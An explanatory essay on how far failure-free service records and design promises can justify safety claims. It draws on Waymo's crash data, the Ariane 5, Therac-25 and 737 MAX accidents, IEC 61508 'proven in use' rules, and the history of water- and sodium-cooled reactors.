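In the hypothetical comparison, the new system is as safe as the established one only if the probability that it has a fault that would cause a catastrophe once in 100 years falls from 5% to about 1%.

The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that the fault is present start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and must fall to 0.01. Each failure-free unit-year multiplies them by about 0.99, because a faulty unit has a 99% chance of surviving a year, while a sound one almost certainly will. After n failure-free unit-years, the odds are 0.053 × 0.99^n, which reaches 0.01 when n is about 165, for example with 165 units running for one year or ten units running for 16.5 years.

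This is far less than the 30,000 failure-free unit-years that the rule of three would require to show, with 95% confidence and no prior knowledge, that the new system fails less than once in 10,000 years. The trial can be short because the analyst already has good reason to think the design is sound. An analyst who began with a 20% doubt about the design would need about 320 unit-years.

The conservative method also works when the analyst doesn't know how serious the undiscovered fault would be. If the fault could have any failure rate, the worst one for a trial of n unit-years is about 1 in n, which is high enough to matter but low enough to have a fair chance of staying hidden. Just over 190 failure-free unit-years are then enough to bring the expected failure rate down to that of the established system. The accuracy of the 5% therefore matters much more than the accuracy of the analyst's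 guess about the fault's failure rate.

The trial itself carries about a 4% risk of catastrophe, because the system has a 5% chance of being faulty and a faulty system has about an 81% chance of failing at some point in 165 unit-years. The established system would carry a risk of about 1.6% over the same period. The owners should therefore hold the trial where people could survive a failure, for example at a remote site, at low power or with a proven backup in place. A single failure would raise the probability of a fault from 5% to more than 99%. If no such place exists, the owners would have to risk a catastrophe to gain evidence meant to help them avoid one.

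### What the miles show about driverless cars

Society can survive a crash involving one car, so driverless cars can build up a record on public roads. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to the figure Zhao and colleagues use. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe.

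Prior knowledge can greatly change that distance. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 90% sure, before any road tests, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability falls on a rate just above the human one. The odds that the cars are safer then start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the distance is 476 million miles. An assessor needs good evidence to be 90% sure, such as a simple, verified backup that can bring the car to a safe stop.

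Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) gave a total of more than 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace the fleet passed 275 million in July. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death, and a single death would raise that to about 435 million. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes, so its mileage alone doesn't show that it has passed this test. The company itself considers its mileage too small for a statistical claim about fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance.

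The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because such crashes are more common. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had on similar streets. Even allowing for luck, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of crashes, given 3 observed, is about 8.

Waymo had no such crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its figures show a 100% reduction in each. The rule of three shows how much the strength of this evidence differs between the cities.

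| City | Miles driven | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record supports a serious-crash rate at least 70% below that of human drivers. The upper bound for Austin is only just below the human rate, and the upper bound for Atlanta is above it. Human drivers would average about two serious crashes over the Atlanta distance, and about 15% of the time they would have none.

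These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but they come from crash reports that federal regulators require, and the company publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, provides some independent support. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles, which found 81% fewer injury crashes and a 68% lower crash rate overall than for human drivers. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

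Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The serious-injury figures support a claim about deaths only if fatal crashes make up a similar share of serious crashes for Waymo as for human drivers. That may be true, and Waymo points out that its cars do not speed or drive drunk, but it is an assumption about the design, and the cars have not yet driven enough miles to confirm it.

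Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The company says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a statistical comparison, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more road testing a new version needs after the old one has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% confident in the old version's design but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse. The same arithmetic applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each version needs at least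 some road testing of its own.

For ordinary crashes, it is reasonable to treat each mile as a separate trial. But a serious fault in a software update could affect every car in the fleet on the same day, so for that kind of disaster the number of trials is closer to the number of updates. After a hundred updates without a disaster, the upper bound on the chance that the next one causes a disaster would be about 3%, even if the fleet had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

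## Checking that an old record applies to a new use

A failure-free record supports a prediction only if future use resembles the use that produced the record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in one particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote in 1993, nobody could use failure data from one environment to predict the failure rate in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software.

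So a system is only ever proven for a particular use. In the earlier worked example, the established system lost its advantage over the new one as soon as it carried the same 5% doubt, and a change of use can add that doubt even if the system itself stays the same.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry board traced the accident to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures how the rocket is pointing and moving (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one as a backup. Their design, especially their software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

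One function in that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This was left over from a feature that let the launch team restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown, instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a normal alignment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

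The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to reach that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read them as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and broke up.

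The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. To see the difference, they needed the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because no Ariane 4 flight could trigger it.

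Engineers would have found the fault in a ground test if they had mounted the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals from the predicted flight. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but it dropped this plan in 1992, partly because it regarded them as already qualified. The board accepted the technical reasons for that decision but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

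### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. No official body ever investigated. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, regulators' records and letters.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both were versions of older machines that hospitals had used without a computer. The computer only made the machines more convenient to use, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which physically stop the beam if something is out of place. AECL reused software from both machines in the Therac-25 but replaced many of the interlocks with software checks, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*.

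The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the energy. The filter sat on a turntable, and if the machine fired the strong beam when the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. One part of the program had already set the machine up from the original entry and did not check for changes. Another part read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the position for electrons. The software apparently never compared the two. The patient should have received 180 rads. The display showed an underdose, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000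 rads. He died five months later. Three weeks after the accident the operator made the same correction with another patient, who also died.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing entries triggered the fault, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. The software had seemed safe on the older machine only because the hardware prevented its errors from causing harm.

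AECL assumed that its software could do without that protection. In its 1983 safety analysis, it left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. AECL could have checked its assumption better by recording every time an interlock stopped a Therac-20 and finding out why. The blown fuses were evidence of how the same software would behave in a machine without those circuits.

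### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board based on preliminary findings, examines how Boeing had judged the risk of the control function involved in both crashes.

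The 737 MAX was based on an aircraft with a long service record. Its new engines were larger and could push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added MCAS, a function that automatically brings the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing built MCAS as an extension of an existing trim system and later expanded it to work at lower speeds.

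On both flights, the left sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow gave a false high reading. It read about 20 degrees above the right sensor on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian one. MCAS acted on a single sensor, so one false reading was enough to make it push the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up while the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes on the Lion Air flight, and the crew did not fully counter the last few pushes. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched the electric trim off, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. The flight data suggest that the trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

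Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it at once and follow a known procedure, which was in line with FAA guidance. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a failed sensor. In the accidents, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to recognise the stabiliser problem among these warnings. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said they did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

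It was plausible that a crew could handle the failure. The day before the crash, a different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same false reading, eventually switched off the electric trim, and landed safely. But Boeing had assumed that crews would respond promptly and correctly every time. It could have tested that assumption by failing one sensor in the simulator, letting all the alarms go off, and watching how a range of crews responded.

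MCAS was one cause of the accidents, but the established airframe was not. Indonesia's final report also blamed inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

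### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson argues that reliable parts can make an unsafe system, because safety is a property of the whole system. Ariane 5 is the clearest of the three examples. Both inertial units were healthy, but each detected an error and shut down, as its specification required. That requirement was meant for random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to shut down a broken unit and switch to a spare.

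The other accidents support the argument less directly. The Therac-25 software had a coding error, which Leveson and Turner call unusual because most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. The software was reliable only in that it seldom failed, working tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. The Therac-20 is better evidence for Leveson's argument, since it contained the same error and hurt nobody. In the 737 MAX, one part did fail, because a sensor gave false readings. The MCAS software met its requirements, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), but those requirements were unsafe when a sensor failed.

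Leveson's claim is arguably close to true by definition, because if "reliable" means "meets its specification", then every accident caused by a bad specification is an accident with reliable parts. But the claim still matters in practice, because it implies that testing each part against its specification will not find this kind of danger.

Daniels and Tudor report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under the main aviation guidelines failed to meet its requirements. However, software that met its requirements has contributed to several accidents. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran a runway in Warsaw, partly because the software waited for both main landing-gear struts to register the aircraft's weight before it deployed the spoilers and reverse thrust. In 2007 another A320, with one thrust reverser known to be out of order, overran a runway in São Paulo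 after the pilot pulled only the other engine's thrust lever back into reverse. The software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse before either reverser would work.

These cases show that reliable parts can make an unsafe system. They don't show how often this happens, because people hold inquiries into reused software only when it causes trouble.

### The case for changing a little at a time

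If a new use can undermine an old record, an obvious precaution is to change as little as possible. Littlewood and Strigini set out the argument for changing a system in small steps. Designers keep the trusted design and replace one part, preferably one that has proved weak. They test the new part, under extra stress if they can, to show that it is better than the old one. If the system is simple enough, they can then use a model of how its parts work together to show that the whole has improved too. Users run this version until it has a convincing record of its own before the designers change anything else. Over many generations, a product of ordinary reliability could become extremely reliable.

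The argument can fail even for machinery, because reinforcing one part of a structure sometimes shifts the strain to another part that cannot take it. It is even weaker for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs stop getting more reliable after a long history of repairs, because each new repair is as likely to do harm as good.

Deciding what counts as a small change is also hard. Past experience supports a prediction about a new program only if the new program is similar to the old ones. Engineers can point to the same developer, the same tools or the same kind of task, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how much each should count. They ask whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system, which controls an aircraft electronically. Daniels and Tudor avoid the problem by requiring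 the old and new conditions of use to be identical, but that rules out most cases in which people want to reuse something.

The size of a change is better judged by how many of the old design's assumptions it affects than by how many lines of code it alters. Counting altered lines would not have warned anyone about the accidents above. Ariane 5's inertial software was nearly identical to Ariane 4's, and the dangerous change was in the flight path. On the Therac-25, the dangerous change was the removal of the interlocks. MCAS was an addition to an existing system, but it gave the software a new ability to push the nose down repeatedly. Counting affected assumptions still takes judgement, because some are never written down.

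Sometimes it is safer to change more of the old system. The Ariane board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, which meant altering software that had worked for years. Leveson goes further, saying that rewriting an entire program to get a clean, simple design may often be safer than reusing parts of an old one. But a rewritten program has no track record and may have new faults, so rewriting makes most sense when the program is small enough to check thoroughly or the old one is too tangled to understand.

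Stepwise change is still a sensible default. Littlewood and Strigini recommend it where it is feasible and the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Designers can help by running separate functions on separate hardware, so that a fault in one is less likely to spread to another.

### What a "proven in use" claim requires

Safety standards allow some credit for past use. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. One of its annexes, which is guidance and not a binding requirement, gives the amount of failure-free history that existing software needs for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures. Those for 95% confidence are:

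| Level | Demands, if the system acts only when called on | Hours, if it runs continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

These figures match the rule of three. Even the 3 million hours for SIL 1 amount to about 340 units running for a year.

The assumptions behind the rule of three apply here too, and Daniels and Tudor make them stricter. The new user must run the same version of the software on the same hardware, with an identical pattern of inputs and operating conditions, and someone must keep an effective record of faults. The count of hours starts again after a failure, even if the developers fix the fault. It also starts again after any other change to the software, unless the developers can justify why the change does not invalidate the earlier data.

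Daniels and Tudor doubt that such claims are sound for most software even then, because a program's behaviour can depend on its stored data and on the date. For example, a program that counts demands with a 16-bit counter could handle 65,535 of them correctly, more than enough for SIL 3, and give a wrong output on the next one. Or suppose a hundred copies of a program that cannot handle 29 February started running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 they would have run for a total of about 3.5 million hours without a failure, enough for SIL 1, and all hundred would fail the next day.

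These examples are a good reason not to rely on the hours alone, but a service record can still be useful. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may be valid for a simple interlock that stores nothing between uses. For other software, a reviewer can ask what the program stores and which dates, counts and limits it has not yet reached. The standard used for airliner software is stricter and does not let engineers treat the software's assurance level as a failure rate.

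### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a "proven in use" claim could ask:

1. **Which version earned the record, and on what hardware?** If the supplier has combined several versions, how much of the record belongs to the one on offer?
2. **What range of conditions did the old use cover, and what will the new use add?** The Ariane board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits. If the supplier cannot state them, the reviewer does not know whether the new use is inside them.
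3. **What else kept the old system safe?** This includes interlocks, backups and alert operators, and the reviewer should ask how often they had to step in. It also matters whether a backup is really separate. Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.
4. **What can the system do now that it could not do before?** Someone should reassess the hazards whenever its powers grow. Boeing did so after it extended MCAS in 2016, but kept the same hazard rating and the same assumptions about pilots.
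5. **Does the new use need every function?** The Ariane board recommended that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed.
6. **Would anyone have heard about a failure?** AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had already received an overdose. A lack of reported failures is weak evidence if the manufacturer does not pass reports on.
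7. **What must people do when something fails?** If their response is part of the safety argument, they should practise with all the alarms and confusion that the failure would cause.
8. **Has anyone run the real system under the new conditions?** A test that replaces the reused part with a model of it can miss a fault in the part itself.

The Ariane board also wanted people from outside the project to take part in reviews and judge whether the arguments were sound, rather than just check that someone had done the paperwork.

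Even after an unsatisfactory answer, part of the old record still applies. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the inertial units worked at Ariane 4's speeds. Where the old and new uses differ, the reviewer should treat the system as new and concentrate the testing there. This may take little extra work. Ariane 5 would have needed a ground test using its own trajectory.

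## How far to trust the promises of a new reactor design

A new design has no service record, so a buyer has to judge it by what its designers expect. Hyman Rickover, the US Navy's reactor chief, gave a reason to discount those expectations in his June 1953 memo, *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors*. He distinguished academic reactors, which nobody is building, from practical reactors, which are under construction. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, suits many purposes, and needs hardly any development. A practical reactor is large, heavy, complicated, expensive and late, and its engineers spend immense effort on problems that sound trivial, especially corrosion.

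A designer working on paper can erase a mistake or put off an awkward problem as a technical detail, while a builder has to spend labour, time and money fixing both. Rickover added that people with unbuilt designs have more time to write reports and talk to officials, and that they speak confidently because they don't yet know what will go wrong. Officials therefore hear more about unbuilt designs, and more favourable things, even if nobody is lying.

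Rickover was hardly neutral, since his own water-cooled prototype had first produced power five days before the date of the memo, according to a history of the submarine Nautilus from the U.S. Naval Institute. Still, the memo gives a good reason to expect any unbuilt design to get bigger, cost more and take longer than planned, as Rickover's own project did. The planners of the Nautilus started with a hull 18 feet across and a little over 2,000 tons, and the growing reactor and its shielding pushed them to 30 feet and more than 3,000 tons. Readers can't use the memo to tell a good paper reactor from a bad one, because both look simple and cheap before anyone builds them. Nor is it an argument for old designs, since Rickover's prototype was itself new.

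### Nautilus and Seawolf

The Navy came close to a fair test of two reactor designs in the 1950s, when it built one submarine with a water-cooled reactor and another with a sodium-cooled one. Both reactors were new, but water cooling was the more familiar technology.

Early studies had compared gas, sodium and water as coolants for a submarine reactor. With the materials of the late 1940s, a gas-cooled reactor would have been too large. Liquid sodium carries heat away very well, and a sodium-cooled reactor was expected to get more miles from the same fuel because it could run hotter and make better steam. Sodium also stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, which saves weight. But it burns in air, reacts violently with water and becomes highly radioactive in a reactor. It also freezes at around 200°F, so a sodium plant needs heating even when shut down, according to the Naval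 Reactors Historical Association's *S1G/S2G Liquid Sodium Reactor*. Almost every pump, valve and heat exchanger would need new development.

Water looked less impressive on paper because it had to stay under high pressure and produced poorer steam than modern turbines could use. But a small water leak was no great problem on a ship, and industry had decades of experience with most of the equipment. Nobody knew whether radiation would break the water down or whether the fuel's metal casing would survive in it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission put water first but, because of those doubts, kept sodium as a backup.

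Rickover gave the water reactor to Westinghouse and the sodium reactor to General Electric. Idaho National Laboratory's *Neutrons*, a chapter of the laboratory's history, describes how he also skipped the usual small-scale trials. Westinghouse built a full-scale prototype inside a replica of the submarine's hull while the shipyard worked on the real one. The prototype had to match the submarine so closely that a coffee maker had to be removed because the submarine would not have one in that spot.

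The Nautilus put to sea in January 1955. The following year, the prototype of its reactor ran continuously at full power for 66 days. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), a history of the programme based on full access to its records, reports that the submarine travelled 62,000 miles on its first load of fuel, 90,000 on its second and 140,000 on its third.

The sodium prototype started up in the spring of 1955, about two years behind schedule. Its designers had worked hard to keep sodium and water apart, using double-walled tubes with mercury between the walls so that stray mercury would reveal a leak. In June the plant ran at full power for the equivalent of 2,000 miles. In July mercury turned up in the sodium because the steam generator was leaking. Before the end of the summer, the superheaters, which raise the temperature of the steam, were leaking too.

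By then the Seawolf had left the slipway, and it was too late to give it different equipment. It reached full power at the dock in August 1956 and soon developed a small leak. The American Nuclear Society's *Seawolf Tries Sodium* quotes Rickover telling Congress that finding and fixing the leak took three months of work around the clock. The work was difficult partly because sodium stays radioactive for days, so a crew could not go straight in to make repairs. In November Rickover decided to replace the reactor with a water-cooled one.

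The Seawolf nevertheless sailed for almost two years on sodium. With its superheaters bypassed, it reached about 90% of its intended speed. It covered more than 71,000 miles and once stayed submerged for 60 consecutive days. Nobody had to enter the reactor compartment in all that time. The sodium reactor was late, hard to repair and somewhat underpowered, but it never caused a catastrophe. So the comparison is good evidence about schedules and maintenance, but very weak evidence about the risk of a severe accident.

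Writers also disagree about what went wrong. Loewen (2012), in *The USS Seawolf Sodium-Cooled Reactor Submarine*, blames the superheater steel, which the planners chose because they had missed Navy research showing that sodium damaged it. If he is right, a better steel might have saved the design. Loewen was president of the American Nuclear Society at the time and worked for GE Hitachi on a sodium reactor. Hewlett and Duncan report that the leaks mattered to Rickover, but less than sodium's inherent limits, since even a minor fault could shut the plant down for a long time. They also describe years of argument between Rickover and General Electric, whose laboratory had many research scientists and, in his view, too few engineers. A better-run project might have had more success with sodium.

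Even so, the problem with the steel was probably more than bad luck. The sodium reactor needed new equipment almost everywhere, which created more chances to overlook a problem like that. The water reactor needed less new equipment, and some of what it used was deliberately old-fashioned. The turbine makers, for example, went back 20 years to find designs for low-pressure steam.

The Soviet navy later had a similar experience with a different liquid metal. Its Alfa-class submarines, which Loewen calls the fastest operational military submarines ever built, used lead and bismuth to cool their reactors. In port they needed outside heating to keep the coolant liquid, and when the navy could no longer maintain that heating, the reactors froze solid.

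### Calculating the risk of an accident

Engineers can learn within a few years whether a submarine's reactor is behind schedule or leaks. Core melts are far too rare to measure that way, so engineers estimate their frequency with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out what would have to fail next, multiply the probabilities along each sequence, and add up the results for the sequences that end in a damaged core.

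The example below uses invented numbers. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, because the products of fission are still decaying, and this plant needs electricity to pump the heat away. It loses its connection to the grid once in ten years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If neither starts, the crew has a few hours to restore power and fails one time in ten. If the generators fail independently, the yearly probability of core damage is

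0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. Now add a second branch. Once in every 1,000 grid failures the cause is a flood, which also drowns both generators and keeps the power off for days. That branch contributes

0.1 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000 a year. The flood accounts for 99% of the total risk. An analyst who didn't think of it would report a figure about 100 times too low, although every number in the calculation was correct.

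At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the emergency generators. Three reactors had shut down as designed, but their cores melted because the operators could not keep them cool.

The method is still useful because it shows which failures matter most. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, when most regulators were worrying about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. In the example, an analyst who has thought of the flood can see that moving the generators uphill would do far more good than buying a third one. The total is the least trustworthy part of the result, because it includes only the branches that somebody thought of.

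Failure rates are harder to estimate for a new design. The rates for diesel generators come from thousands of generators, while a new kind of sodium pump may have no failures on record because so few of the pumps exist.

### Calculated risk and actual core melts

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor operates. Designers of newer plants calculate much lower figures, such as Westinghouse's estimate of about 1 in 2 million for the AP1000, a recent water-cooled design.

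The world's commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five of their cores have melted in the accidents that everyone counts: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate in the 1975 study. Critics of nuclear power take this as proof that the calculations are far too optimistic, and some also count the partial melts in early and experimental reactors, which raises the rate further.

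Defenders of the 1975 figure answer that the three melts at Fukushima had a single cause and that Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no close Western equivalent. The figure came from two American reactors and was never a forecast for the whole world. The table shows that the method of counting makes a large difference. Its last column gives the probability of at least as many melts or accidents as were counted if the rate were 1 in 20,000.

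| What is counted | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents with a core melt, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents with a core melt, United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

The American record is compatible with the 1975 figure. The worldwide record casts serious doubt on it only if each core at Fukushima is counted as an independent event, which is wrong. But this is a weak defence of the calculations, because they consider one reactor at a time and so leave out some of the worst events that can damage several reactors at once. Those events matter to a town near a plant with several reactors.

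Defenders also say that the old rate no longer applies, because operators changed their training after Three Mile Island and added portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. This is plausible, but critics can reply that engineers had already learned from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl before the tsunami at Fukushima exposed a weakness that those accidents had not. There have been too few accidents to tell how much safer the older plants have become.

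The AP1000's operating record is too short to show how safe the design is. The six units in operation have run for fewer than 50 reactor-years combined. By the rule of three, a record that short can't rule out a core melt every 17 reactor-years. Confirming the calculated rate would take 6 million reactor-years, and that rate is so low that even a small chance of a mistake in the calculation adds more to the estimated risk than the rate itself. There is still good reason to think the design is safer than its predecessors, because it can cool its core for three days without diesel generators, using water that flows down from tanks. The claim that this removes a known route to disaster is much better supported than the claim that the design is 100 times safer.

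### Lyman's assessment of the new designs

The AP1000 at least uses water as its coolant, like most existing plants. Many companies now want to build reactors cooled by sodium, helium or molten salt, which they often describe as safer. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, promised "enhanced safety" from its sodium-cooled Natrium reactor, according to Oil City News' *Natrium nuclear plant coming to Wyoming may not improve on existing water* (2021).

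Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reviewed hundreds of documents to test such claims. *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (Lyman, 2021) compares the new types with ordinary water-cooled reactors, called light-water reactors, on safety, waste, uranium use, and the risk that their materials could be used for weapons. Lyman points out that most of the "advanced" designs are based on ideas that are many decades old.

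He rates sodium-cooled reactors as less safe than light-water ones. Apart from fire, he worries most about boiling. If the sodium in a large reactor of this kind boils, the chain reaction usually speeds up, which makes more heat and boils more sodium. Chernobyl had a similar flaw. Designers can reduce the effect but can't fully remove it from a reactor of commercial size.

Lyman also rates molten-salt reactors as less safe. Their supporters say the fuel can't melt down because it is already liquid. He replies that a loss of cooling could destroy such a reactor within minutes, and that the hot salt is corrosive and constantly gives off radioactive gases, which the plant has to trap.

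He found too little information to decide about helium-cooled reactors. Their fuel is tiny uranium grains inside layers of carbon-based material, which hold in radioactive substances at temperatures up to about 1,600°C. That is an advantage, but manufacturers have not shown that they can make the fuel consistently enough, and researchers had to stop one test early when the fuel began to leak. Designers also rely on the fuel to justify leaving out the leak-tight building that surrounds a light-water reactor.

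The Union of Concerned Scientists' press release, *Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better Than Current* (2021), was more sweeping than the report. Lyman concluded that there was little evidence that the new types would be significantly safer, which does not show that they are more dangerous. His ratings are also mostly qualitative judgements, because nobody had studied the new types as rigorously as light-water reactors.

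But greater doubt about the new design is enough to favour the established one, and Lyman documents many reasons for it. He considers today's light-water reactors far too vulnerable to accidents like Fukushima, yet he would still spend the research money on improving them, because engineers know much more about how they fail.

### The case for passive cooling

Supporters of the new reactors make a serious argument that many of these designs can cool themselves. Passive cooling relies on effects such as gravity, natural circulation and the expansion of hot metal, so it can work without pumps, electricity or quick decisions by operators. Three Mile Island and Fukushima both became disasters because people or machines failed to keep water moving over a core that had already shut down.

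The best-known demonstration took place in April 1986 at EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. Engineers disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main pumps while the reactor was at full power. As the core grew hotter, it expanded and more neutrons escaped, so the chain reaction died down by itself without damaging the fuel. Later that day they cut off the reactor's normal way of removing heat, and it shut itself down again. In 2023 operators in China switched off the cooling at a new helium-cooled plant, and both of its reactors cooled down naturally.

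These tests prove that the principle works, but as with any old record applied to a new use, the results may not fully carry over to other reactors. Lyman (2021) compared Natrium with EBR-II in *UCS Perspectives on NRC Licensing of Advanced Reactors and Fuels*, a presentation to the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Natrium is more than 13 times as powerful, and boiling sodium would increase its power, whereas it would have reduced EBR-II's. Lyman also quotes the NRC's review of PRISM, one of Natrium's forerunners. The review accepted the description "passively safe" only on the condition that the sodium did not boil.

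Lyman's criticisms can go out of date, as can the promises made to buyers, because the design of an unbuilt reactor can still change. He listed Natrium as having only electromagnetic pumps, which stop at once when they lose power. The version the NRC reviewed has several mechanical pumps instead.

Reactors cooled by liquid metal are called "advanced", but they have a long operating record. Loewen counts more than 400 reactor-years, in test reactors, submarines and a few power stations. EBR-II ran for 30 years, and a sodium-cooled power station in Russia has supplied electricity since 1980. The record also includes a partial core melt at Fermi in 1966 and a sodium fire in 1995 at Japan's Monju reactor, which hardly ran again. Even if Fermi were the only core accident in those 400 reactor-years, we could not rule out a rate as high as one per 85 reactor-years. Many of the reactors were experiments,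 so that figure is a poor guide to the risk of a modern design, but the record is nowhere near enough to show that sodium is safer than water.

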